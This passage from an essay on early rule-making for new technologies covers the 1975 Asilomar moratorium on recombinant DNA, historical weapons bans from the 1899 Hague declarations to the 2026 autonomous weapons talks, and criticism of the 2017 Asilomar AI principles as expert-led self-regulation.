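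Their letter, published in July, asked scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment "until the potential hazards... have been better evaluated" or someone found a way to contain the hazards. The first kind gave bacteria toxins or antibiotic resistance they did not already have. The second joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in a cell. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the letter also warned biologists not to take lightly any plan to put animal DNA into bacterial plasmids, the small loops of DNA that carry genes between bacteria. Boyer and his collaborator Stanley Cohen signed the letter, although the technique was their own.

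*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that everyone appears to have kept the pause. Roy Curtiss, at the University of Alabama, stopped experiments he already had under way, so the moratorium constrained research as soon as it began. But the request was modest, since it covered only a few experiments and the letter also called for a meeting early the next year to reconsider them. Scientists were less faithful to a less conspicuous promise. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the NIH, had persuaded his superiors to share certain hybrid viruses only with scientists who signed an agreement about precautions, and a number of those who signed did not keep to it.

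### Four days at Asilomar

About 150 scientists came back to Asilomar in February 1975, some 60 of them from outside the United States. Berg chose the guests, and critics have charged ever since that the meeting shut out the public.

A working group proposed a detailed classification of experiments by hazard. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked which of its members had ever handled organisms that could cause one, and they admitted that they had too little experience. Anderson and a colleague also presented evidence that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted the pause to end without categorical restrictions.

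Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, championed the idea of weakening the bacteria and viruses scientists worked with so that the microbes could not survive outside the laboratory. This approach, called biological containment to distinguish it from sealed rooms and cabinets, made agreement easier. Some participants stayed up that night designing a safer virus.

On the third evening a law professor, Roger Dworkin, described what courts might do to scientists whose organisms hurt someone. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and on the last morning participants voted that most work should resume with safeguards and that some experiments should not yet go ahead. Only four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, voted against it. Cohen later said that scientists had been afraid to speak their minds, so the vote may overstate the agreement. A new NIH committee met the day after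 the vote and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

### The containment levels

The NIH issued full guidelines in the summer of 1976. Bernard Talbot, an NIH official, described them in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983). They prohibited some experiments outright and assigned each of the others a level of physical containment:

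| Level | What the laboratory needed |
|---|---|
| P1 | The standard of an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for certain operations |
| P3 | Air that flows inward through the whole laboratory |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets, with scientists working through sealed gloves |

Each experiment also had a level of biological containment. EK1 meant strain K-12 with approved plasmids or viruses. For EK2 and EK3, scientists had to use bacteria that were weakened further, for example by making them depend on nutrients found only in the laboratory, and had to have evidence that the bacteria would die if they escaped.

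The guidelines bound only laboratories with federal funding. Members of Congress introduced sixteen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, partly to cover private companies, but neither chamber voted on any of them. Companies largely followed the guidelines anyway, and 51 of them had registered their safety committees with the NIH by 1983. Some cities acted on their own. In 1976 the council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a halt to P3 and P4 work at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents, including a nurse and the owner of a heating oil business, studied the matter. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board let the work go ahead with a few extra restrictions.

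### Testing the hazard

In June 1977 a workshop of experts at Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that the K-12 strain of *E. coli* was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not turn it into a disease-causing organism. Researchers at the NIH also tested whether bacteria carrying viral DNA could infect an animal with the virus. They put DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice and causes tumours in rodents, into weakened *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. Mice that swallowed the bacteria did not catch the virus.

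In a related study, Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979) tested how dangerous the viral DNA was by itself, since bacteria might burst and release it. *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* reported that injected DNA was roughly 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than whole virus at infecting mice. An infective dose by injection was between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of a microgram, but animals that ate whole micrograms, at least a thousand times as much, did not become infected. This was reassuring about the accident that had worried Pollack, in which gut bacteria spread a tumour virus.

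Susan Wright, a historian of science, has disputed how much the tests proved. Grist reported her account of a meeting where scientists planned the hazard experiments. The meeting's transcript shows some of them conceding that tests with known disease-causing bacteria would make more scientific sense but be bad politics. One called it "molecular politics, not molecular biology". Wright also says that some test animals developed tumours and that officials nevertheless told the press the research was perfectly safe. Tests on weakened bacteria can show that the work most laboratories were doing was safe, but not what would happen if someone spliced genes into a dangerous strain.

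The NIH relaxed the guidelines in December 1978, lowering the containment level for most experiments and exempting the least worrying ones. The revision had taken eighteen months from Falmouth, with a first draft, further scientific meetings, a second draft of 136 pages, a public hearing and 170 written comments. The new version also let anyone propose an amendment, which the committee discussed in an open meeting before an official decided. From then until August 1982 the NIH amended the guidelines about every three months, almost always to loosen them.

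The assumption that safety means keeping organisms contained lasted longer. Marken, who helped to organise discussions at a recent anniversary meeting, argues in *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* that the biologists of 1975 equated the two. That assumption does not suit a modified crop, or a microbe engineered to clean up polluted soil, because these work only if people release them.

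### Wasted precaution or cheap insurance

Grace concluded that the dangers that prompted the conference were near-term, arising from experiments scientists could already do, and that they proved effectively nonexistent. Laboratory practice improved because many newcomers to the field had come from chemistry or physics and handled microbes carelessly, and the new rules forced them to learn. This finding rests partly on interviews with Berg, who organised the meeting, although George Church, a Harvard geneticist who was not there, agreed with him.

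People who think the effort was a waste can cite more than the outcome. Anderson's evidence was available at the meeting, and Bernard Davis, another critic, argued from natural selection that spliced organisms would be at a disadvantage in the wild. The rules delayed useful work for years, especially experiments with mammalian DNA, which needed high-containment laboratories that hardly existed. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told Grace that worry about artificial organisms probably drew attention away from the use of natural ones as weapons, which may be the greater danger.

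Defenders reply that precautions can be worthwhile even if no disaster follows, as with fire insurance. In 1974 biologists did not know how likely a disaster was, and the experiments they needed to find out were the ones they feared. Pausing and then resuming under containment let them find out at little risk. Fredrickson thinks a fair judge of Asilomar should ignore the fact that the benefits appeared and the dangers did not, since the participants did not know this would happen.

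Precautions are worth taking only if they would work when the danger is real, and Grace's doubts about this weaken the case for the rules more than the absence of a disaster does. The weakened bacteria turned out to be hardier than their designers believed. Grace also imagines organisms escaping about once a month and better procedures halving that rate. This would halve the harm from an organism that causes stomach aches, but it would delay by only a month the escape of one that could destroy civilisation. Pollack gave another reason to doubt the scientists' judgement when he told an interviewer that he would probably have explained away his concerns if they had threatened his own work.

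The insurance argument is stronger for the pause than for the guidelines. The pause delayed a few lines of research by seven months and gave biologists time to compare what they knew. The guidelines reduced ordinary laboratory risks, but scientists had to work under the strictest parts for a year and a half after experts had judged K-12 harmless. In the terms of the worked example, the rule's burden was small mainly because the NIH could revise it, and it became much smaller once revision was routine.

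If Congress had passed one of the sixteen bills, loosening the rules could have required another act instead of a notice every few months. Grace thinks the scientists plausibly averted regulation by restricting themselves first. Berg, though, partly credited the prospect of commercial products, which made people lose interest in a ban. Legislators might also never have thought of regulating gene splicing if biologists had not publicly warned that it might be dangerous.

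## The case that interests decide, and the record of weapons banned in advance

The biologists who paused their experiments in 1974 gave up little and expected to resume the work. People who think interests decide whether early rules succeed would say this is why the biologists kept to the pause.

According to this argument, governments and companies readily accept a ban on something that nobody can yet do, because they give up nothing by signing. Once the ban starts to constrain them, those who would profit from breaking it weigh the gain against the likely punishment. Between states the punishment is usually mild, since no police force can arrest a great power. Rules therefore survive only when few people want what they forbid. Historians later find excellent compliance with the surviving rules and credit the rules for it. Google's promise not to build AI for weapons, made in 2018 and dropped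 in 2025, fits this account.

The view that interests decide explains the successes of weapons bans as well as the failures, and historians can test it. If it is right, no ban has ever held back a state that wanted the weapon, could get it, and did not fear retaliation.

### Orchestras that play easy pieces

In the early 1990s several scholars of international law reported that states nearly always keep their treaties, although hardly anyone punishes violations. They blamed the few violations on vague wording, weak administration and unexpected economic change, and recommended consultation rather than punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* that a selection effect had misled these scholars.

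"Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?" gives the example of a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to the music budget have done any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She hears equally few mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, overlooking that her orchestras switched to easier music. States similarly choose which treaties to write, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break, so a high rate of compliance doesn't by itself show that treaties change what states do.

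The error can be large. Suppose twelve of fifty states want a new weapon. A treaty bans it, and all thirty-eight states that don't want the weapon sign, along with two of the twelve that do. Ten years later, no signatory has the weapon and all ten non-signatories do. Someone who compares the two groups will conclude that the treaty cut the chance of building the weapon from 100% to zero. But at most twelve states would have built it without the treaty, and ten built it anyway, so the treaty stopped at most two, or none if those two signed because their generals had already lost interest.

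Downs and colleagues therefore ask how deep a treaty is, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They estimate what states would have done from the situation at signing or from the trend beforehand. In their model, two countries that charge each other tariffs of 100% agree to lower them. As the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. A cut of 5% holds if each country would answer cheating with two rounds of high tariffs. Even if each would retaliate forever, the largest cut that holds is about 37%.

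Most American arms agreements of the Cold War look shallow by this measure. The 1972 interim agreement with the Soviet Union froze the number of launchers for long-range land-based missiles when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had started. Its successor allowed the two sides' nuclear weapons to increase by 50–70%. The Washington naval treaty of 1922, which limited the size of ships and fleets, was much more ambitious, and its members cheated. Two American aircraft carriers exceeded the limit of 33,000 tons by nearly 3,000, and one Japanese cruiser was a fifth heavier than Japan had announced.

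Some later treaties are harder to dismiss. One abolished a class of missiles and another cut long-range nuclear warheads by 40%, though neither set a punishment for violators. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet Union was falling apart, so its earlier behaviour is a poor guide to what it would have done without the treaties. They may be right, but then their theory depends on a counterfactual that nobody can measure well.

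When states ban a weapon in advance, they cannot know at signing how deep the treaty is, because that depends on how useful the weapon turns out to be.

### The Hague, 1899

In 1899 delegates from 26 states met at The Hague to write laws of war. They adopted three declarations, which prohibited bullets that expand in the body, shells designed to spread suffocating gas, and, for five years, dropping projectiles from balloons. No army had gas shells yet. Alfred Mahan, a naval officer in the American delegation, said that the charge of barbarity "has always been made against new weapons, which have nevertheless eventually been adopted". The United States did not sign the declaration on gas. *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts, 2015), a law professor's survey of attempts to control weapons, opens with Mahan's remark.

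*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a study from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, describes what happened next. France threw tear gas grenades in August 1914, to no effect. In October, Germany fired 3,000 shells of a chemical irritant at British troops, who did not notice it. In January 1915, Germany fired 18,000 shells of tear gas at the Russians, but the gas turned to liquid in the cold. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine towards the French and British lines. The cloud killed or injured about 6,000 French troops.

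Britain and France protested that Germany had broken international law. Germany answered that the declaration covered only projectiles, and that its troops had released the gas from canisters. This was correct about Ypres, though Germany had already fired gas shells twice. Within months Britain was releasing chlorine too. Both sides were soon firing gas from artillery and had stopped pretending to comply. By the end of the war they had fired 66 million gas shells. Gas killed about 90,000 people, less than 1% of the war's dead.

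Advocates of acting early say that states should agree before anyone knows who will gain, as the delegates of 1899 did on gas. That agreement lasted until Germany thought gas would give it an advantage. By 1915 Germany had the world's leading chemical industry and an army stuck in trenches, so it had more to gain from gas than its enemies and more reason to try something new.

The ban on bombing from balloons failed in much the same way. The 1907 conference renewed it, but France and Germany, which were both developing military aircraft, did not join. The 1907 rules of land warfare also prohibited the bombardment of undefended towns by any means. In August 1914 a German airship bombed the Belgian city of Liège and killed nine civilians. Germany later made 78 air raids on Britain, which killed about 1,400 people.

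The declaration on expanding bullets survived. Britain had used such bullets in its colonial wars and did not accept the ban until 1907, so at least one great power gave up a weapon it had wanted. It gave up little, because ordinary bullets also put soldiers out of action.

### Whether a broken rule still helped

Richard Price, a political scientist who studied the taboo on chemical weapons, argues that the 1899 declaration mattered even though armies broke it, because it put gas in a separate, forbidden category before any army had come to depend on it. When Germany used gas in 1915, the Allies could call it a crime, and Germany had to argue that the declaration covered only projectiles, not gas released from canisters. Other horrible inventions of the war, such as the flamethrower, had not been forbidden in this way and became ordinary weapons.

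The wording of later treaties supports him. In 1922 the five main victors of the war signed a treaty that banned gas and stated that the civilised world had "justly condemned" it, as if the matter were already settled. That treaty never took effect because France did not ratify it, but the Geneva Protocol of 1925 repeated the prohibition and did take effect. In the Second World War, Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas and hardly used it in battle.

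Bombing shows that an early ban is not enough to create a taboo. Gas and bombing were both banned in 1899, and both terrified the public in the First World War. In 1938 the League of Nations unanimously condemned the bombing of civilians. When war came, Britain, France and Germany all accepted President Roosevelt's appeal to spare civilians, and Germany then bombed Poland, which could do little in return. Britain and Germany avoided bombing each other's cities until 24 August 1940, when German crews lost their way at night and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in response, and within weeks neither side was holding back.

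Scharre and Lamberth explain the difference partly by Schelling's idea of a prominent line, such as "no gas", which an enemy can recognise without discussion. A rule that permits bombing factories but protects the houses next to them is a matter of degree, and crews who could barely find a city could not follow it. Commanders could also lock gas away, whereas bombers flew every night.

They think the more important reason was that by 1939 generals knew gas would not win battles and that the enemy would reply in kind. When they joined the 1925 protocol, many states declared that it would stop binding them if an enemy used gas first. Japan used gas against China, which had none, and decades later the Syrian government gassed its own citizens, who could not retaliate. Britain planned to use gas if Germany invaded. In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider gassing German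 cities and told them to leave morality out of it. The chiefs advised against it on military grounds.

Fear of retaliation doesn't fully explain this restraint, though. Gas has some military value even against a prepared enemy, because soldiers in masks see badly, tire quickly and shoot less accurately. Yet few armies have used it since. States that joined the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed 99% of their declared stocks by 2022. If only the threat of retaliation with gas kept states from using it, they would be foolish to destroy their own stocks.

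Price's argument seems right about the category and the wording. It is much weaker at explaining why soldiers did not use gas in 1940. His own claim that the horror of gas drew on the old horror of poison is also a reason not to give the declaration too much credit. France and the Holy Roman Empire had agreed to ban poisoned bullets in 1675, and the 1899 conference prohibited poison separately. The diplomats of 1925 could have built on those rules even without the declaration on gas.

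### The Baruch Plan

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons by international agreement came after two bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but before any country except the United States could make one. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the US representative, presented a plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, starting with uranium mining, and inspect the rest. It would punish violators, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

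Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first agree to ban the bomb and destroy all stocks within three months, and work out controls afterwards. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

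Each side wanted the other to make the first concession. Baruch's plan would have let inspectors map the Soviet Union's mines and factories while the United States still had its bombs. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs with no way to check whether the Soviet Union was building any. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, during the talks. Historians still argue about whether either government expected the other to accept.

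The Baruch Plan had everything that Downs and colleagues say a deep agreement needs, including inspection and certain punishment, but the Soviet Union rejected those parts. A government that suspects it may want to break a rule has good reason to refuse strong enforcement, so the deepest treaties may fail before anyone signs them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 avoided this problem by letting five powers keep their nuclear weapons.

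### Blinding lasers

By the 1980s armies used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and engineers knew that a modest laser could permanently destroy a soldier's sight. Sweden and Switzerland raised the problem in 1986. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) then brought together eye specialists, lawyers and military officers for several meetings, and published their findings. In 1995 the campaign group Human Rights Watch publicised American laser programmes. Campaigners had no victims to show, so they compared blinding lasers with poison gas.

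States adopted a ban on blinding lasers in Vienna in October 1995, as the fourth protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. The protocol prohibits the use and sale of lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye, or to an eye behind ordinary glasses. The ban applies even if blinding is only one of a weapon's purposes in combat. But the protocol does not prohibit making such lasers, and it excludes blindness that is a side effect of lawful use, such as when a laser used to disable binoculars blinds the soldier looking through them. Laser range-finders, laser bomb guidance and "dazzlers", which blind people temporarily, remained lawful.

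Scharre and Lamberth judged in 2022 that the ban had worked remarkably well, and no army is known to have used a laser to blind its enemy permanently. The protocol would allow temporary blinding, which the Philippine coast guard accused a Chinese ship of inflicting on some of its crew with a laser in February 2023.

The interests camp sees the ban on blinding lasers as a perfect example of a rule against something nobody needed. Scharre and Lamberth partly agree, since they attribute the ban's success to its narrowness and to dazzlers, which disable an enemy temporarily but for long enough. But there was some demand for blinding lasers in 1995. A Chinese company was advertising a portable laser at arms fairs as a way to damage eyes, and the US Army was preparing to buy a rifle-mounted laser. The Pentagon announced a policy against deliberately blinding lasers that September and cancelled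 the rifle laser in October, the month the protocol was adopted.

The Pentagon may have acted out of self-interest, because cheap lasers in every army would have threatened American pilots more than most. That would support the claim that interests decide, but weaken the conclusion that rules have no effect. A state may want a weapon if its enemies have it, but still prefer that nobody has it. A ban is then in its interest, but only if it expects others to comply. A clear treaty helps create that expectation, so in such cases it changes what states do even though their preferences stay the same.

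### Counting the attempts

Scharre and Lamberth's study lists 44 attempts to control weapons, from ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. Nobody knows whether three of the ancient laws worked. Of the other 41 attempts, 29 (about 70%) had at least some success, six failed, three lasted only briefly, and three held during the Cold War and then collapsed.

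They found that a weapon's military value matters most. Attempts to control a weapon also did better when it seemed especially cruel, when few countries had to agree, when each could see what the others were doing, and when a similar weapon was already banned. Banning a weapon outright worked better than restricting its use. For example, rules that let submarines attack merchant ships only after the crew had reached safety collapsed in wartime because submarines could not follow them without exposing themselves. Whether an agreement was legally binding made almost no difference.

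Scharre and Lamberth recommend that bans on weapons that do not exist yet define them by purpose, because technical details go out of date. The 1868 St Petersburg Declaration banned explosive bullets lighter than 400 grams. Armies now use several kinds of ammunition that violate its wording, but they have generally not used bullets meant to explode inside a person. The 1899 gas ban covered projectiles but not canisters, while the protocol on blinding lasers defines the banned weapons by their purpose.

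Watts examined thirteen types of weapon and identified six properties that affect whether states will accept a rule: effectiveness, novelty, how widely armies have deployed the weapon, whether ordinary military medicine can treat its wounds, how much it upsets the balance of power, and notoriety. Weapons tend to be harder to regulate when they are effective and widely deployed and their wounds are treatable. Novelty can make regulation easier or harder.

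Two attempts to control guns show the importance of demand. In 1523 Henry VIII of England limited gun ownership to people with an income of at least £100 a year. When he went to war with France in 1543, he extended it to every male aged sixteen or over. Japan's rulers moved all the country's gunsmiths to one city in 1607 and bought so few guns that some of the smiths took up making swords. The policy lasted about 250 years, until an American fleet arrived in 1853 with cannon that far outclassed Japan's. Japan had almost no foreign enemies during that time, so there was little pressure to abandon the policy.

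The same pattern appears among rules that states made before a weapon was in wide use:

| Rule | Value of the weapon to armies once they could use it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive bullets, 1868 | Low, since ordinary bullets also disable soldiers | Armies kept to its purpose |
| Gas shells, 1899 | Seemed high in the deadlock of 1915 | Broken in the first months of war |
| Bombing from balloons, 1899 and 1907 | High once aircraft improved | Lapsed or ignored |
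| Nuclear weapons in orbit, 1967 | Low, since missiles on the ground reach the same targets | Held |
| Nuclear weapons on the seabed, 1971 | Low, since submarines can move and hide | Held |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Low, since dazzlers have a similar effect | Held |

This seems to strongly support the view that interests decide, but the middle column is less reliable than the others. Nobody measured these weapons' value independently, and it is easy to conclude that a weapon was of little use because nobody used it. Similarly, Scharre and Lamberth count an agreement as successful if states restrained themselves, but they do not estimate what each state would have done without the agreement. Some of their 29 successes may be treaties that required their members to give up nothing they wanted.

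### The talks on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon uses sensors to select and attack targets, without a person choosing each one. States have discussed such weapons for more than a decade under the convention that produced the laser protocol. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

Its five-yearly review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Beforehand, in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups asked for one year of negotiations on a binding protocol, before autonomous weapons became entrenched in military practice. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations. In September, Reuters had already reported American and Russian resistance in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*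 (Le Poidevin, 2026).

The conference ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). A group of government experts will draft it and recommend its legal status, and it could still become a binding protocol (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one.

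In October, 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for treaty negotiations. But The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported that the countries with the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant. These countries are like the ten outsiders in the example of the fifty states. Even a treaty with 163 members would do little about autonomous weapons if none of the main producers joined.

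The laser protocol passed under the same consensus rule, so procedure can't be the only obstacle. Armies expect much more from autonomous weapons than they did from blinding lasers, because autonomous weapons could keep fighting when an enemy jams a drone's radio link to its operator. It is also harder to write a simple rule for them. Some air defence systems have long been able to fire at incoming missiles without a person approving each shot, and few governments would give those up. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the others. Its proposal is closer to the failed rules on bombing than to "no gas", although a ban on weapons that target people might be clear enough to work.

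In *Autonomous weapons*, Watts (2016) applied his six properties to these weapons and thought a specific treaty unlikely in the immediate future, mainly because nobody knew how effective they would be. Ten years later there is still no treaty. This counts against the argument that agreement is easier when governments do not know who will gain, since governments that did not know what the weapons could do preferred to keep their options open. It may also soon be too late to act early. Campaigners say that armed drones have already struck targets on their own in some conflicts, though armies have not yet deployed them widely.

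### Telling restraint from indifference

To show that a norm restrained anyone, a historian first needs evidence that somebody wanted to do what it forbade. Budgets, prototypes and sales brochures are better evidence than speeches. The American rifle laser is a useful case because the army had a programme and cancelled it in the month of the ban. Stronger evidence would be an internal memorandum showing that an official wanted to keep the programme and lost the argument because of the coming protocol.

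Secrecy and excuses are also informative, because a state that does not want a weapon has nothing to hide. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty against them. The treaty failed to stop the programme, but it may have made the weapons harder to test and use openly. Germany's argument about canisters suggests that the 1899 rule had some influence on how Germany wanted to be seen, though hardly any on what its army did.

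A ban is best tested when the banned weapon suddenly becomes more valuable. By 2022, 164 states had joined the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel land mines, and members had destroyed more than 53 million mines. Scharre and Lamberth suspected that many had given up weapons they were not using anyway, and noted that Finland and Ukraine had talked of leaving in 2014, after Russia seized Crimea. In 2025, three years into Russia's full invasion of Ukraine, Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, all of which border Russia, gave notice that they would leave. Most members far from Russia stayed. The treaty made those five countries slower to rearm, since they had destroyed their stocks or never built any, but it could not keep them in once they felt threatened.

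The same test will apply to whatever the experts in Geneva produce by 2028. If the text bans only weapons that no army has planned or tested, even perfect compliance will not be evidence of whether the ban works. If it bans something a member is already buying, that member's next defence budgets will show whether it has stopped.

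## The case that early rules serve those who write them

Unlike people who think interests decide outcomes, members of the fourth camp think early rules can change a great deal, mainly to the advantage of whoever organizes the rule-making. The camp's best-known scholars, who study science from the outside, are Sheila Jasanoff at Harvard, Benjamin Hurlbut at Arizona State University and the late Sheldon Krimsky at Tufts University.

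The argument holds even if everyone acts in good faith. The experts who build a technology are often the first to notice that it might be dangerous. They decide whom to invite and what to discuss, pick the dangers they understand best, and write a rule for those dangers. When legislators ask whether the country needs a law, the experts can point to their record of following the rule. But nobody has asked who will own the technology, or whether people want it. By the time the public raises these questions, companies have invested and, as Collingridge warned, change has become expensive.

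This kind of rule passes the first two of the four tests, because the experts adopt it and obey it. The critics object that the experts alone decided which harms counted.

### What the biologists left out in 1975

Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha made this case against the 1975 Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA in *CRISPR Democracy*, a 2015 essay in Issues in Science and Technology. They wrote it when leading biologists wanted to use Asilomar as the model for governing CRISPR, a cheap and precise method of editing genes. They point out that Americans dominated the 1975 meeting and nobody came from the developing world. The organisers kept biological weapons and ethics off the agenda. The participants barely touched on ecology and did not discuss patents or the effects on farmers. They also set aside the deliberate release of engineered organisms because they felt unable to assess the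 risks reliably.

When companies later began selling genetically modified crops, people fought over the questions the meeting had skipped. Protesters destroyed test plots, shoppers boycotted the food, and the dispute reached the World Trade Organization. Jasanoff and her co-authors interpret the conflict as citizens reopening questions the scientists had closed.

The omissions had different causes. The scientists at Asilomar left out biological weapons because they thought a recent treaty had dealt with them, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. But members of the Soviet delegation were involved in their country's secret weapons programme, as Cobb (2025) notes in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, so the scientists who could have exposed the gap had strong reason to keep quiet.

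Money is a more awkward case. A few weeks before the meeting, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly sought a patent on a key gene-splicing technique. Cobb, a historian of genetics, thinks that if this had come out, the biologists' self-restraint would have looked like a way of getting rich. Krimsky went on to study such ties, and he surveyed scientists' corporate affiliations for Science for the People's *Decoding Biotechnology* (1985). He also observed that scientists seldom think themselves open to the influences that sway public officials, as Stevens and Newman (2025) recall in *Asilomar déjà vu?*

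The organisers were frank about wanting to keep the government out. Stevens and Newman quote one organiser, David Baltimore, telling an MIT audience in 1974 that the meeting was a way of "avoiding governmental responses". Senator Edward Kennedy complained afterwards that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." Calling it private was a little unfair, since journalists attended, though they had no vote.

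Some biologists also objected at the time. Robert Sinsheimer, a molecular biologist quoted by Inf'OGM (2025), complained that same year that nobody at Asilomar had explicitly considered where the research might lead, including the genetic engineering of people. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that self-regulation led the public to acquiesce at first but to distrust scientists in the long run. It is harder to show that the meeting caused the distrust. Engineered insulin and engineered crops both came out of the science that the 1975 rules governed, and the public accepted the insulin far more readily. Jasanoff and her co-authors acknowledge that biomedicine had an easier time. Something besides who attended the meeting must therefore explain the anger about crops. Perhaps the benefits were clear to diabetics but not to shoppers.

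### Second thoughts in 2000

In February 2000 Alexander Capron, one of the few lawyers at the 1975 Asilomar meeting, brought many of its leaders back to Asilomar, along with historians, ethicists and government officials. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, report that those present agreed the 1975 model no longer suited new technologies, for three reasons. Opinion on biotechnology had become too polarised for consensus. The fight over genetically modified food had shown that promising safe containment did not address people's commercial and ethical objections. And scientists now had financial interests that undermined their claim to govern themselves.

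The original organisers spoke most strongly about money. Maxine Singer said they had not foreseen venture capital, or researchers who invested in their own work, oversold it and kept quiet about its ill effects (Krieger 2000, *Genetic researchers cite specter of profits*). Fredrickson, the former NIH director, said entrepreneurs were hiding bad results by calling them proprietary. They had in mind Jesse Gelsinger, who had died the previous September, aged 18, in a gene therapy experiment at a University of Pennsylvania institute whose director had founded a company that helped to pay for it. Medical centres then sent the NIH 691 reports of serious ill effects in gene therapy trials, and a congressman's review found 652 were late.

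But the agreement was narrower than Blue and Hogan suggest. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gene Therapy Called Too Risky* (2000), most of the scientists still defended self-governance, and the other scholars replied that it avoided open public debate. Singer thought the public would have accepted modified food more readily if agricultural scientists had held their own Asilomar. The meeting issued no formal statement. Its participants broadly agreed that commerce had changed biology, but they did not agree that experts should give up the lead.

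In a 2015 article, excerpted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), Capron wrote that a group dominated by scientists was now too self-interested and unrepresentative to settle such broad questions. He thought experts should clarify the issues and leave policy to a more democratic process.

### The criticism applied to AI

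In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, invited AI researchers and executives to Asilomar, where they agreed on 23 voluntary principles for AI. Blue and Hogan argue that the institute used the prestige of the 1975 Asilomar conference and repeated its faults. They make three claims, some better supported than others.

Blue and Hogan object that the principles promoted longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a leading priority now. They say that talk of superhuman machines drew attention away from harms that researchers had already documented, such as biased software and surveillance. The institute did care about the far future, and its choice of venue and guests let it set the agenda. But the principles also covered personal data and the sharing of benefits, though Blue and Hogan find those parts vague.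 Their contrast between present harms and distant speculation is also less convincing now that Lifland and colleagues expect AI to outdo the best human research teams in 2027. And they fault the 2017 meeting for looking beyond what its experts understood, whereas Jasanoff and her colleagues fault the 1975 meeting for refusing to do so. Both criticisms can be right only if the critics are really objecting to who chooses the subject.

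Blue and Hogan are more convincing when they say that the process shut out the public. Outsiders could read the principles but had no part in drafting them, and well-known critics of the industry, such as Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, neither attended nor signed. The paper wrongly puts attendance at over 1,000. IIIM, an Icelandic AI institute whose director attended, gave the number as 150. The organisers' account, Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*, describes a workshop for their grant recipients followed by a conference of two and a half days, which fits the smaller number much better. Blue and Hogan may have confused guests with signatories, who numbered in the thousands. They also state that all the talks are public, although Conn says that the organisers posted only those they had approval to post. Both corrections strengthen their argument, because a meeting of 150 people with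 some talks kept private is more exclusive than the one they describe.

They also claim that the process strengthened industry's control over how society governs AI. The guests did include people with a great deal to gain, such as Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Eric Schmidt of Alphabet. The Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017) also lists Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Blue and Hogan quote Berg's 2008 warning that once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late" for the Asilomar approach, and such scientists arguably dominated AI from the start.

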